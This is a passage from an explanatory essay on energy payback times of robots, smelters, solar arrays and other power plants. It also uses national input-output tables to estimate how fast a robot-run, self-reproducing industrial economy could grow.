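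Converting emissions to energy requires an assumption about the energy source. If all the emissions came from generating electricity on the German grid, at the 0.546 kg per kilowatt-hour that Stuhlenmiller and colleagues use, the robot took about 3 GJ to make, or 90 MJ/kg. If they came from burning fuel, the figure would be about 140 MJ/kg for coal and 240 MJ/kg for natural gas. The real supply chain uses a mixture of sources, and some of the emissions come from chemical reactions instead of energy use. A value near 100 MJ/kg, like the one assumed earlier for humanoid robots, looks reasonable but may be somewhat low, because Stuhlenmiller and colleagues modelled the manufacture of the parts only in simplified form.

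In the example, the arm moves 2 kg workpieces continuously for 36,000 hours and uses 6,913 kilowatt-hours, an average of 192 watts. At 90 MJ/kg, its breakeven time is 184 days. This is almost the same as for the milling centre running around the clock, because the robot takes about five times as much energy per kilogram to make but also draws about five times as much power per kilogram. About half of that power goes to the controller, the brakes and other equipment that runs whether or not the arm moves. A more efficient robot would draw less power and so have a longer breakeven time.

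Nobody seems to have published a comparable breakdown for a humanoid robot. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models how fast the number of such robots could grow and names component fabrication as one of their energy demands, but leaves energy limits to a more complete model. At a rough 100 MJ/kg, a billion 70 kg robots would take 7 EJ to make, just over 1% of the energy the world uses in a year. The energy needed to make them would not prevent the world from building that many over a decade or two.

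Computer chips are the most energy-intensive part of a robot by weight. A square centimetre of silicon wafer weighs about 0.18 grams, and turning it into finished circuits takes roughly a kilowatt-hour. This is about 20,000 MJ per kilogram of silicon, hundreds of times the figure for packaged power switches. But a robot needs very little silicon, and even 100 square centimetres of chips would add only 360 MJ, about an eighth of the energy embodied in the UR5 and its controller.

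Living things build complex structures with much less energy per kilogram. Freitas and Merkle calculate that an *E. coli* bacterium uses about 48 MJ/kg to copy itself, while their own design for a microscopic assembler would need 3,800 to 15,000 MJ/kg.

### Smelters and other plant

Heavy industrial plant draws far more power for its weight than robots and machine tools do. The 2026 solar-grid design includes an aluminium smelting cell, the steel tank in which the current separates metal from oxide. Its designer specified the lightest cell that would last a year:

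| Part | Mass (tonnes) | Embodied energy (GJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon electrodes | 44.9 | 1,570 |
| Steel shell and supports | 27.0 | 360 |
| Aluminium conductors | 4.3 | 327 |
| Molten salt | 14.0 | 210 |
| Firebrick lining | 24.7 | 74 |
| Concrete foundation | 86.4 | 71 |
| Rectifier, which supplies direct current | 0.5 | 22 |
| Total | about 202 | about 2,630 |

The carbon electrodes account for 60% of the energy embodied in the cell. The concrete accounts for less than 3%, although it is over 40% of the mass. The cell averages 13 MJ/kg, slightly less than the materials of the milling centre.

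The cell makes about 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes 62 TJ at 76 MJ/kg. Building the cell took 2.6 TJ, so it breaks even after 2.6/62 of a year, or 16 days. But the 62 TJ includes the energy that other plants use to refine ore and make electrodes, and the refinery's equipment also takes energy to build. Measured against only the cell's own electricity, about 39 TJ a year, the breakeven time would be about 25 days. Construction time also matters. The cell's lining has to warm up slowly so that it does not crack, and the designer allows up to five weeks from making the cell's materials to the first metal, more than twice the 16-day breakeven time.

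The designer estimated breakeven times for 36 kinds of plant in this way, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 doing much of the sizing. The times are targets for equipment nobody has built, so he checked the most important ones against the 2017 US input-output tables. For each sector, he divided the energy embodied in its buildings and machines by the energy embodied in the supplies it uses, assuming an all-electric economy whose factories run at the rate they would in an emergency.

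| Process | Design breakeven (days) | Nearest US sector (days) | Sector relative to design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel refining | 12 | 72 | 6 times |
| Aluminium smelting | 16 | 38 | 2.4 times |
| Copper smelting and refining | 21 | 72 | 3.4 times |
| Road transport | 38 | 732 | 19 times |
| Making transmission towers | 78 | 84 | 1.1 times |
| Making silicon power switches | 151 | 235 | 1.6 times |
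| Installing equipment on site | 242 | 68 | 0.3 times |

For the same flow of energy, today's plant weighs one to six times as much as most of the designs, which is an ambitious but believable difference for equipment that has to last only a year. The sector figures are crude. The tables lump copper and nickel into one sector and so give both 72 days, which means the sixfold gap for nickel may be unreliable. On-site installation is heavier than in today's economy because the design uses robots for work that people now do, and the tables don't count people as capital.

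These differences become important at high growth rates. By the 1 + λb rule, in an industry that doubles every month, the design's smelting cells would raise the energy needed to make aluminium by 37%, and today's smelters would raise it by 88%. The effect is larger for power switches, which would take 4.5 times their direct energy with the design's semiconductor plants and 6.4 times with today's.

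Road transport is the only process where the design departs completely from current experience. Its trucks run around the clock, while the trucks in the tables work ordinary hours, and the adjustment for emergency running does not correct for this difference. For a truck that now works one shift a day, driving around the clock could explain a factor of three or four at most. The remaining factor of about five would have to come from lighter vehicles, better loading or flaws in the comparison. With today's trucks, an industry doubling every month would spend about 18 times as much energy on road transport as the trucks use, compared with 1.9 times for the design.

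## Measured payback times of solar arrays and other power plants

A new silicon solar array has an energy payback time of about a year, depending on its location, according to Philipps and Warmuth's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026), a data compilation from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE. Arrays of the early 1990s needed about five years. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) traces this decline through 40 life-cycle assessments dating from 1976 to 2014.

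### Where the energy goes

The most detailed public data on solar manufacturing are in *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) from IEA PVPS, a solar research programme within the International Energy Agency. The report's silicon data average the records of 83 factories, 82 of them in China, that wanted to qualify their products for French solar tenders. These factories have 29% of the world's capacity for making polysilicon, the purified raw material, and 9% of its capacity for making finished modules. French tenders favour panels with low emissions, so these factories may be cleaner than the industry as a whole.

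Manufacturing starts in an arc furnace, where carbon strips the oxygen from quartz. This takes 12 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per kilogram of silicon, and the carbon supplies roughly as much energy again. The usual purification method, the Siemens process, turns the silicon into a gas and deposits it on rods heated to over 1,000°C, which takes 52.7 kWh/kg and some extra heat. Manufacturers then melt this polysilicon, pull a single crystal from the melt (13.1 kWh/kg), saw it into square bricks and slice these into wafers 130 micrometres thick. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) gives another 16.6 to 19.9 kWh per square metre for turning wafers into cells. This range comes from a study of manufacturing costs in 2018, so it may be out of date.

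About 40% of the silicon in a crystal ends up in wafers. Most of the rest is offcuts, which go back into the melt, but the sawdust is usually too impure to reuse. Each square metre of wafer therefore needs about 0.43 kg of new polysilicon, although it weighs 0.295 kg.

The table adds up the energy needed to make a square metre of a large solar farm. The silicon rows use the factory data. The other rows assume rough weights of 10 kg for glass, 1.5 kg for the aluminium frame, 1 kg for plastic, 10 kg for the steel mounting, and 0.8 kg for the aluminium and copper in the cables and electrical equipment. The energy per kilogram is 10 MJ for glass and the delivered-energy figure given earlier for each other material. The modules convert 23.2% of sunlight to electricity, the 2024 average for the leading type of cell. The site receives 1,700 kWh of sunlight per square metre a year, and losses from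 heat, dirt and wiring reduce the output by a quarter.

| Step or part | Energy (MJ per m²) | Days of output needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Smelting silicon from quartz | 44 | 15 |
| Purifying it into polysilicon | 85 | 29 |
| Growing crystals and slicing wafers | 44 | 15 |
| Making cells | 60 | 21 |
| Glass | 100 | 34 |
| Aluminium frame | 114 | 39 |
| Plastic layers | 28 | 10 |
| Steel mounting | 130 | 45 |
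| Cables, inverter and transformer | 50 | 17 |
| Total | 655 | 225 |

The total is a low estimate because it leaves out module assembly, chemicals, silver contacts, transport and work on site. The true payback time of a solar farm in a sunny place is probably between this figure of seven and a half months and a year.

The silicon takes just over a third of the energy, or nearly 600 MJ per kilogram of finished wafer. This is about 20 times the thermodynamic minimum for making pure silicon from quartz, but the gap is narrowing. About a tenth of the world's polysilicon now comes from fluidised-bed reactors, which grow silicon on grains suspended in a stream of gas and use only 10.8 kWh/kg. If every manufacturer switched to them, the payback time would fall by nearly three weeks.

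The parts around the module now take a larger share of the energy needed to build a solar array. *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013) reported that installation and all the components other than the module took 13% of the energy in 2013. In the table, the mounting and electrical equipment take 27%. In Stucki's figures for a rooftop system in Central Europe, parts other than the module account for 37% of greenhouse gas emissions, although emissions are only a rough guide to energy. Manufacturers have made wafers thinner and cells more efficient, but each module still needs a steel frame to hold it up in the wind.

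### Sunlight, efficiency and the local grid

The farm in the table would take about 330 days to pay back its energy at a site with 1,150 kWh of sunlight per square metre a year, typical of Germany, and about 165 days in a desert with 2,300 kWh. According to Philipps and Warmuth, the efficiency of commercial silicon modules has risen from about 17% to just under 25% in ten years. If the energy needed to make each square metre had stayed the same, this improvement would have shortened the payback time by almost a third.

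Published comparisons between countries exaggerate the effect of sunlight. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) gives Fraunhofer ISE's figures for the same Chinese-made module on roofs in different countries, which range from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada. This threefold gap is larger than the difference in sunlight, and much of it probably comes from converting the panels' output into primary energy at the efficiency of the local grid. India's coal plants burn about three joules of fuel for each joule of electricity, so a kilowatt-hour from a panel there counts as about three kilowatt-hours of primary energy. It counts for less in Canada, which gets most of its electricity from dams.

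The grid that supplies the factory also affects the calculated energy use and emissions of making a panel. Louwen and colleagues report that making a panel in China causes almost twice the greenhouse gas emissions of making it in Europe, with a smaller but still significant difference in primary energy. Neither difference means that Chinese factories use more electricity. IEA PVPS assumes that each step uses the same number of kilowatt-hours in every region and changes only the mix of power stations that supplies them. These differences disappear for an industry that runs entirely on its own solar panels.

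### Three payback times for one array

The standard method for solar panels counts both the factory's electricity and the array's output as primary energy. Louwen and colleagues count each joule of electricity as 3.2 joules of primary energy. Some critics accept this conversion for the factory but reject it for the output, because an array delivers electricity and saves fuel only if a fuel-burning plant stands idle as a result. They compare the primary energy that went into the array with the electricity it delivers, which makes the payback time 3.2 times as long.

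Payback calculations for a self-powered industry should count electricity as delivered, both in the energy used to make an array and in the array's output, and should assume that electricity replaces today's furnace fuel joule for joule. The standard method makes the payback time too short because it values the array's electricity at the fuel it could save, and an industry with no fuel-burning plants has no fuel to save. The critics' method makes it too long because it counts three joules of fuel for each joule of electricity a polysilicon plant uses, although a solar array can supply that joule directly.

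The array in the table takes about 300 MJ of electricity and 355 MJ of fuel per square metre, if all the energy for glass, steel and plastic comes from fuel. The three methods then give these results:

| Method | Energy to build (MJ per m²) | Yearly output (MJ per m²) | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary energy on both sides | 1,320 | 3,420 | 141 days |
| Delivered energy on both sides | 655 | 1,065 | 225 days |
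| Primary energy in, electricity out | 1,320 | 1,065 | 452 days |

An industry that reinvested everything could double in about five months using the figures in the middle row, or ten months using those in the bottom row. Assuming that each joule of fuel is replaced by a joule of electricity is also slightly pessimistic, because electric furnaces often waste less heat than burners do.

IEA PVPS also reports a *non-renewable* payback time. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the time an array needs to generate the equivalent of the non-renewable primary energy used to make it. This leaves out the energy from dams, wind and sunlight that went into the panels. In *An Assessment of the Environmental Impact of Construction Materials*, a comparison of silicon and perovskite power plants, renewable sources supply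 29% of the silicon plant's lifetime energy use. A solar breeder, which runs only on its own panels, would have a non-renewable payback time close to zero but would still take time to double. The measure is therefore suited to climate policy, not to calculating a limit on growth.

Life-cycle assumptions about ageing also need adjusting for a fast-growing industry, because most of its panels are young. The reference rooftop system in IEA PVPS (2024) delivers an average of 976 kWh a year per kilowatt of rated capacity over 30 years, with panels losing 0.7% of their output annually. In its first year, the same system would deliver about 1,090 kWh, which makes the payback time about a tenth shorter. The calculation can also leave out the second inverter, which the 30-year system needs after 15 years.

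Some long payback times come from disputed data rather than the choice of units. Ferroni and Hopkirk's results are equivalent to payback times far longer than those of other recent studies, and even of much older ones. Louwen and colleagues reject the study because they think it greatly overestimates the energy needed to make panels and underestimates the panels' output and lifetime. The 2026 factory records give little support to very high estimates of manufacturing energy.

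### Storage and power lines

Solar farms produce nothing at night, and published payback times usually leave out whatever supplies power then. One kilowatt of panels at the 1,700 kWh site yields about 3.5 kWh a day. Delivering this evenly around the clock would require a battery that holds roughly 2 kWh. Estimates of the energy needed to make lithium batteries vary widely, but at 700 MJ per kilowatt-hour of storage, the battery would take 1,400 MJ to make, half as much as the panels and their equipment. That would raise the payback time from 225 days to about 340, or to almost a year once the battery's losses are included.

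If factories instead ran only while the sun shines, their buildings and machines would stand idle most of the time, and their plant breakeven times would grow. A machine that repays its own energy in six months of continuous running would need two years if it ran six hours a day. Some plants cannot stop for long. If an aluminium smelter loses power for more than a few hours, the metal and salt in its cells freeze.

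Long power lines add less to the payback time than batteries do. A direct-current line that carries 8 gigawatts (GW), roughly the scale of China's largest lines, might contain 40 tonnes of aluminium and 60 tonnes of steel per kilometre. A thousand kilometres would then embody about 3.8 petajoules (PJ, 10¹⁵ joules), or 0.48 MJ per watt of capacity, not counting the converter stations at each end. If the line takes electricity straight from solar panels, it runs at only about 15% of its capacity on average and adds about five weeks to the payback time. With storage at the solar farm, it could run at full capacity around the clock and would add less than a week. A battery next to the panels therefore offsets some of the energy used to make it, because a smaller line can deliver the same electricity.

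### Wind, nuclear and fossil plants

New wind turbines probably have shorter energy payback times than solar panels, and shorter than the year or so that Kessides and Wade assumed. A modern onshore turbine contains roughly 130 tonnes of steel and iron and 400 tonnes of concrete per megawatt of capacity, which take about 2 million MJ to make. At an average output of 35% of capacity, the turbine would generate that much energy in about two months, though blades, copper, manufacturing and transport could double this time. Stucki's emissions data support this comparison with solar. European wind power causes 14.1 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, compared with 19.7 grams for rooftop solar in Central Europe, even though wind turbines usually have shorter lives over which to spread the emissions from building them.

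Nuclear plants need much less material for the energy they deliver. If a one-gigawatt reactor contains 50,000 tonnes of steel and 250,000 tonnes of concrete, producing these materials takes about 0.85 PJ. The reactor delivers about 28 PJ in a year, so it delivers 0.85 PJ in 11 days. Kessides and Wade's payback time of about six weeks, which also covers machinery and construction work, is therefore plausible.

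By the same data, coal plants have an energy payback time of about eight weeks if their fuel is not counted. A plant with 40% efficiency burns 2.5 joules of coal for each joule of electricity, so it would never reach payback if the coal were counted.

Including construction time shrinks these large differences in payback time. The table is based on Kessides and Wade's construction times and on the assumptions that builders spend the energy evenly over the construction period and that the industry reinvests all its output. The payback times for solar and wind are rounded to one year.

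| Plant | Payback time (years) | Construction time (years) | Shortest doubling time, instant construction | Shortest doubling time, actual construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1.0 | 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Wind | 1.0 | 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Coal | 0.15 | 4 | 5 weeks | 10 months |
| Nuclear | 0.11 | 6 | 4 weeks | 12 months |

All four types have a shortest doubling time of ten to twelve months. Faster building would help nuclear power most. If crews of robots could finish a reactor in two years, the shortest doubling time of a nuclear programme would fall to under six months. Builders can connect a solar farm row by row, but even if construction took only three months, solar capacity could not double in less than about nine months. Doubling it faster would require panels with a shorter payback time, which means less material or more output from each square metre.

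### Perovskite cells

Perovskites, a family of crystalline compounds, are the leading candidate for this. They absorb light so strongly that a film less than a micrometre thick can replace a 130-micrometre silicon wafer. Philipps and Warmuth list a laboratory record efficiency of 26.9% for perovskite cells, close to the 27.9% record for silicon. Tandem cells, which place a perovskite layer on top of a silicon cell to capture more of the spectrum, have reached 35%.

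If a perovskite layer that took no energy to make replaced the silicon, the array in the table would still need 422 MJ per square metre for its glass, frame, plastic, mounting and cables, and its payback time would fall from 225 days to 145. A tandem panel keeps the silicon but produces more electricity per square metre. At 30% efficiency, its payback time would be about 175 days, plus the time needed to repay the energy for the extra layers. Cutting the payback time to weeks would require replacing the glass and steel as well, as designs for thin, short-lived panels do.

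Energy figures for perovskites still depend on assumptions about factories that do not yet exist at scale, whereas those for silicon come from dozens of working plants. *An Assessment of the Environmental Impact of Construction Materials* finds a lower lifetime energy demand for the perovskite plant than for the silicon one, but it is a modelling study. IEA PVPS keeps an inventory for perovskite-silicon tandem panels in an annex and did not update it in 2026, because the technology has no significant share of the market.

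### Fifty years of solar growth

No other energy source has grown as fast for as long as solar power. The world had less than one megawatt of solar panels in 1975 and 230 GW in 2015, an average growth of 45% a year according to Louwen and colleagues. IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025) puts the total at more than 2,260 GW by the end of 2024, with 553 to 601 GW installed that year. Wambach and Libby (2026), in *Advances in Photovoltaic Module Recycling*, give a total of about 2,800 GW for 2025, which implies that the world added about 540 GW that year.

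| Period | Capacity at start and end | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–2015 | under 1 MW to 230 GW | 0.37 | 1.9 years |
| 2015–2025 | 230 GW to 2.8 TW | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| 2024 | about 1.7 TW to 2.26 TW | 0.28–0.31 | 2.2–2.5 years |
| 2025 | 2.26 TW to 2.8 TW | 0.21 | 3.2 years |

These are rated capacities, of which the panels deliver about a seventh on average. The ten-year figure agrees with Philipps and Warmuth, who put market growth at about 27% a year. Growth seems to be slowing, since additions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024. If additions in 2026 stay at that level, capacity will reach about 3.3 TW by the end of the year, and the doubling time will lengthen to almost four years.

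For much of its history, the solar industry used more energy than its panels produced. Michael Dale and his Stanford colleague Sally Benson estimated when this changed in *Energy Balance of the Global Photovoltaic (PV) Industry* (2013). Earlier analyses had mostly looked at single panels, but Dale and Benson modelled the whole industry, combining published estimates of the energy needed to make and install panels, the fall in this energy over time, and the output of panels where they were installed. They concluded that the industry was still a net consumer of electricity in 2010, had a better than even chance of being a net producer in 2012, and would before 2020 make up the electricity deficit from its early growth. Golden reports that about five years before the study, the industry had consumed 75% more energy than its panels produced.

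Since the reinvested share equals λT, an industry that used 1.75 times as much energy as it produced was growing 1.75 times as fast as its own panels could have sustained. Fossil fuels and other power plants supplied the difference.

Louwen and colleagues repeated this analysis with studies from a longer period and counted primary energy instead of electricity. They estimated when the industry had repaid all the energy it had used since 1975, which happens later than the year when its yearly output first exceeds its yearly use. In their realistic scenario, in which arrays lose a shrinking share of their potential output over the decades, repayment came in 2011, with a 95% range from 1997 to 2015. In a deliberately pessimistic scenario, in which arrays always lose half their potential output, the range is 2009 to 2018. The uncertainty is large because nobody measured the output of most early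 arrays, and official statistics for the 1990s sometimes imply impossible yields. Even in the pessimistic scenario, the range ends before 2020, as Dale and Benson's forecast does.

Both studies rely on the fall in the energy needed to make each watt of solar capacity. Louwen and colleagues find that this energy drops by 12 to 13% each time installed capacity doubles, while the price of modules drops by 20%, so the energy halves after about five doublings and the price after about three. Earlier estimates of the limit on solar growth were wrong because they ignored this fall. One study assumed that the energy needed to make panels was fixed, and concluded that single-crystal silicon should grow by no more than about 7% a year.

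The energy needed to build solar arrays seems to have fallen faster recently than the curve predicts. Extended to today's capacity, the curve gives about 13 MJ of primary energy per watt for single-crystal silicon systems, whereas the 655 MJ array took less than 6 MJ per watt. This is partly because the 655 MJ total leaves out some of the energy. But thinner wafers, recycled silicon and more efficient cells have clearly cut the energy per watt sharply since 2015.

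Dale and Benson's forecast of the energy needed for solar growth has also held up fairly well. They estimated that making new panels would take 9% of world electricity at the 2013 payback time, but less than 2% if payback times kept falling. Both figures assume that solar supplies about 10% of the world's electricity, a share it reached in about 2025 instead of 2020. World electricity demand averages 3.1 TW, according to the University of Michigan's *Solar PV Energy* (2026). If each kilowatt of panels yields 1,200 kWh a year, solar supplied about 11% of this in 2025. Making the 540 GW of panels added that year took energy equal to about 2.4% of world electricity if the payback time was one year, or about 1.5% using the 225-day figure.

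### What set the pace

The solar industry's growth slowed as payback times fell, whereas it should have sped up if energy had been holding it back. Around 2008, the industry used 1.75 times as much energy to expand as its panels produced. In 2025, it grew at 0.21 per year with a payback time of about a year, so expansion took only about a fifth of its energy output, or a quarter if manufacturers use the energy a year before the panels start working. The industry could have doubled within a year if it had reinvested all its energy output, but at its actual growth rate doubling took more than three years.

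Demand and money explain the record better. Louwen and colleagues attribute the growth largely to falling panel prices and government support, such as Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity. Subsidies drew investors to Germany, which had about 40% of the world's installed panels in 2013, although Dale remarked that its sunshine "isn't that great". The same panels would have repaid their energy in about half the time in deserts.

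A lack of factories has also held back growth temporarily. Around 2008, quartz was plentiful but there were too few plants to purify it into polysilicon, and the shortage stopped module prices from falling. Companies then built so many plants that they produced a glut of polysilicon and modules, and prices fell below the long-term trend. Since then, selling and connecting panels has usually been harder than making them. Philipps and Warmuth describe a market moving from subsidies to competitive supply contracts. In Germany, where solar covers just under 17% of net electricity generation, further growth increasingly depends on batteries, flexible demand and the grid.

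Even so, forecasters underestimated the industry. The IEA's 2014 scenarios for 2040 ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 TW of solar panels, and the world passed 1.4 TW before the end of 2024.

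## What national accounts say about how fast industry could reproduce itself

Self-reproducing industry has to build more steel mills, machine tools and buildings as well as power plants. The input-output tables in national accounts show how much each industry needs of the others' products. Damon Binder, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the US figures to calculate a maximum growth rate in his 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

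### Turning purchases into a growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the results into tables. This takes so long that the latest detailed tables describe 2017. They divide the economy into about 400 industries, and the model uses 398 of them.

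For each industry, the calculation requires data on the products used up to make a dollar of output, the products held as buildings and equipment, and how much of that stock wears out in a year. The last two come from government tables of fixed assets. The model also includes the public roads, water systems and power utilities that private firms rely on, which raise the total stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

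If people consume nothing, all output goes into materials for other industries, replacements for worn-out equipment, or new equipment. John von Neumann worked out the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain in the long run without changing its production methods. At this von Neumann growth rate, every industry grows at the same pace, so the mix of industries stays fixed.

### An economy of energy and steel

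A toy economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. Let one unit of energy be 13 GJ, roughly what it takes to make a tonne of steel. Suppose that a power plant producing one unit a year contains one tonne of steel, that a steel mill producing one tonne a year contains 0.05 tonnes, and that nothing wears out.

To make S tonnes of steel a year, this economy needs S units of energy. Its power plants therefore contain S tonnes of steel and its mills contain 0.05 S. Growing at a rate λ means adding λ × 1.05 S tonnes of plants and mills a year, which uses all the steel the mills make:

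S = λ × 1.05 S

The growth rate is 1/1.05, or 0.95 per year, and the economy doubles every 8.7 months.

A power plant here takes a year to produce as much energy as was used to build it, while a mill takes 18 days to make as much steel as it contains. Energy alone would limit growth to 1 per year and steel alone to 20 per year, so the actual rate is 0.95 per year, just below the energy limit. Halving the steel in the power plants would raise the rate to 1.8 per year, while halving the steel in the mills would raise it only to 0.98.

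λ is the same whether goods are measured in dollars or tonnes, provided all buyers of a good pay the same price. If steel cost ten times as much, the value of the steel in every plant would rise tenfold, but so would the value of the mills' output, and λ would not change.

### Results for the whole economy

How fast the real economy could grow depends on how many hours a week its factories run. The table gives the maximum growth rates from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which do not account for construction delays.

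| Factory use | Free labour (per year) | Labour by robots and computers (per year) | Robots and computing ten times as costly (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full use of existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency, day and night with normal maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

In this model, replacing a worker costs little compared with the factories and equipment that each worker already uses. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it runs almost continuously. A $425,000 share of a data centre does the thinking for about 130 full-time employees.

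In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

The rates in the table are for an economy that still has offices, payroll services and drivers' cabs. Removing everything that exists only to serve human workers raises the maximum under emergency use from 0.79 to 1.15 per year, a doubling time of about seven months. If the same economy ran on electricity from large solar farms instead of fossil fuels, the maximum would be 0.48 per year, a doubling time of about 17 months.

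### Why energy limits growth first

A sector's payback time is how long its equipment takes to make enough of the sector's product to build more of that equipment, including what its suppliers use. The table lists the sectors with the longest payback times. The last column shows how fast the electrified economy could double if the sector in each row were the only constraint.

| Sector | Payback time with today's energy system (years) | Payback time with solar power (years) | Shortest doubling time with solar power |
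|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.082 | 1.566 | 13 months |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 | 3 days |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 | 20 days |
| Machine shops | 0.052 | 0.053 | 13 days |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 | 13 days |
| Material-handling equipment | 0.046 | 0.046 | 12 days |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 | 7 days |
| Whole economy | 0.87 | 2.08 | 17 months |

The last row is one divided by the maximum growth rate. In the toy economy, the two payback times add up exactly to the figure for the whole economy, 1.05 years. The payback times of real sectors do not add up exactly, but their sum is still a useful guide to how much each sector matters.

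With today's energy system, no single sector comes close to setting the limit on growth. Oil and gas has the longest payback time, which alone would allow growth of 9 per year, eight times the actual maximum of 1.15. The maximum is lower because hundreds of sectors each add a little to the payback time of the whole economy. If energy were free, the maximum would rise only to about 1.5 per year, and the doubling time would fall from seven months to five and a half. The payback time of the whole economy would fall by 0.20 years, almost exactly the sum of the payback times for oil and gas and for electric power.

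Wells and gas turbines release energy already stored in fuel, so they can be small for the power they handle. Solar farms must collect dilute sunlight, which takes a great deal of glass, metal and silicon for each watt. In a solar-powered economy, electricity therefore accounts for about 1.6 of the 2.1 years, and its payback time is 20 times as long as that of any other sector listed. Making machine tools or steelworks more productive would hardly speed up such an economy.

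The solar result depends strongly on the farms' payback time. Life-cycle assessments of new arrays give about a year or less, compared with 1.57 years here. If the lower figure is right and the rest of the model is unchanged, the maximum growth rate would be roughly 0.65 per year, or a doubling every 13 months. Input-output tables include suppliers that life-cycle assessments miss, so the true payback time could lie between the two estimates.

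The penalty for solar power was also smaller in an earlier version of the model, which still included the offices. That version replaced fossil fuels with electricity, assuming that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, and used cost projections from a US government laboratory. Its rates under emergency use were as follows.

| Energy source | 2023 costs (per year) | 2030 costs (per year) |
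|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.79 | – |
| Solar, no storage | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 |

In both versions, an economy running on solar power grows more slowly than one burning fossil fuels. Solar without storage cuts the growth rate by less than a quarter in the earlier version and by more than half in the later one.

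### Construction delays

To allow for construction time, the model at first used one delay for buildings and another for everything else. Delays of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment reduce the rate under emergency use from 0.79 to 0.66 per year, and a two-year delay for buildings reduces it to about 0.48. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay is about half the building time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so its average delay was under three months.

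A more detailed version gives each sector its own delay, based on how long the work takes and excluding time orders spend in a queue. A large transformer takes about three months to make, although customers wait years for one. Steel takes about three days, the most advanced chips 90 days, and an airliner's frame nine to twelve months. These delays reduce the rate from 0.79 to 0.68 per year. In the version without offices and other things that serve only people, the rate with delays is 0.88 if robot crews can match the fastest construction on record and permits take no time.

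By the lag equation, a uniform delay of three months would cut the solar-powered economy's growth rate by a tenth, from 0.48 to 0.43 per year, and lengthen its doubling time from 17 months to about 19. The same delay would cut a growth rate of 1.15 per year by a fifth, to 0.92.

### How reliable the numbers are

Binder recounts a famous test of Leontief's method. In 1945, Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But that economy had a fairly ordinary mix of industries, and nobody has tested the method on one where machinery takes up 16 times its present share.

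The results don't depend much on using American data. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the calculation for 18 rich countries with free labour and present factory hours. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The United States rate is also 0.54 in this comparison, which divides each economy into 45 sectors, compared with 0.61 when 398 sectors are used. China is not included because there were no reliable data, but its production uses more labour and less machinery, so its rate may well be higher.

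The figures for single sectors are less reliable than the total. Data on buildings and equipment exist for only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 sectors is assigned the average of a larger group. Measuring inputs in dollars adds another error, because buyers pay different prices for the same input. Aluminium smelters usually pay less for electricity than machine shops do, so they get more kilowatt-hours per dollar, and the tables understate how much energy aluminium takes.

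The 2017 production methods were also designed for expensive workers, which makes them a poor fit for an economy with cheap robots. American factories have spent decades replacing workers with machines, and the maximum growth rate calculated with free labour has more than halved since 1947. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people but needed less equipment per tonne. Another version of the model uses the cheapest production method from five years for each of 97 products. Combined with better management, no offices and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, this gives a maximum growth rate of 1.7 to 1.8 per year. Binder's central estimate for existing or past techniques is 1 to 2 per year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

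The estimate for cheaper equipment relies on an AI model's engineering guesses about how far each kind of equipment could shrink. None of these faster versions switches to solar power, so they apply only while fossil fuels last.

One reader, an engineer, thought even these rates were too low because factories could be made smaller. Many industrial processes run about five times as fast in a machine one-fifth the size, and he estimated that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks. But smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about as much energy for small parts as for large ones. Small machines would shorten the payback time of machine tools, which in a solar-powered economy is already 20 times shorter than that of electricity.

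### Batteries, oil and scarce inputs

One reader of the posts objected that four hours of batteries are not nearly enough to make solar power reliable. Binder agreed, added that batteries can be expensive, and then designed a grid with a cheaper form of storage. Adding any storage that today's industry could supply in bulk would lower the solar growth rates.

Oil is the resource most likely to run short. Building a capital stock five times the present one with today's methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain. One reader replied that factories already turn coal and natural gas into liquid fuel. Binder answered that the shortage applies only to today's methods and that plenty of substitutes exist. If oil and gas needed five times as much equipment per unit of output, the growth rate under emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.58, so a long fossil-fuelled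 expansion could grow no faster than a solar-powered one.

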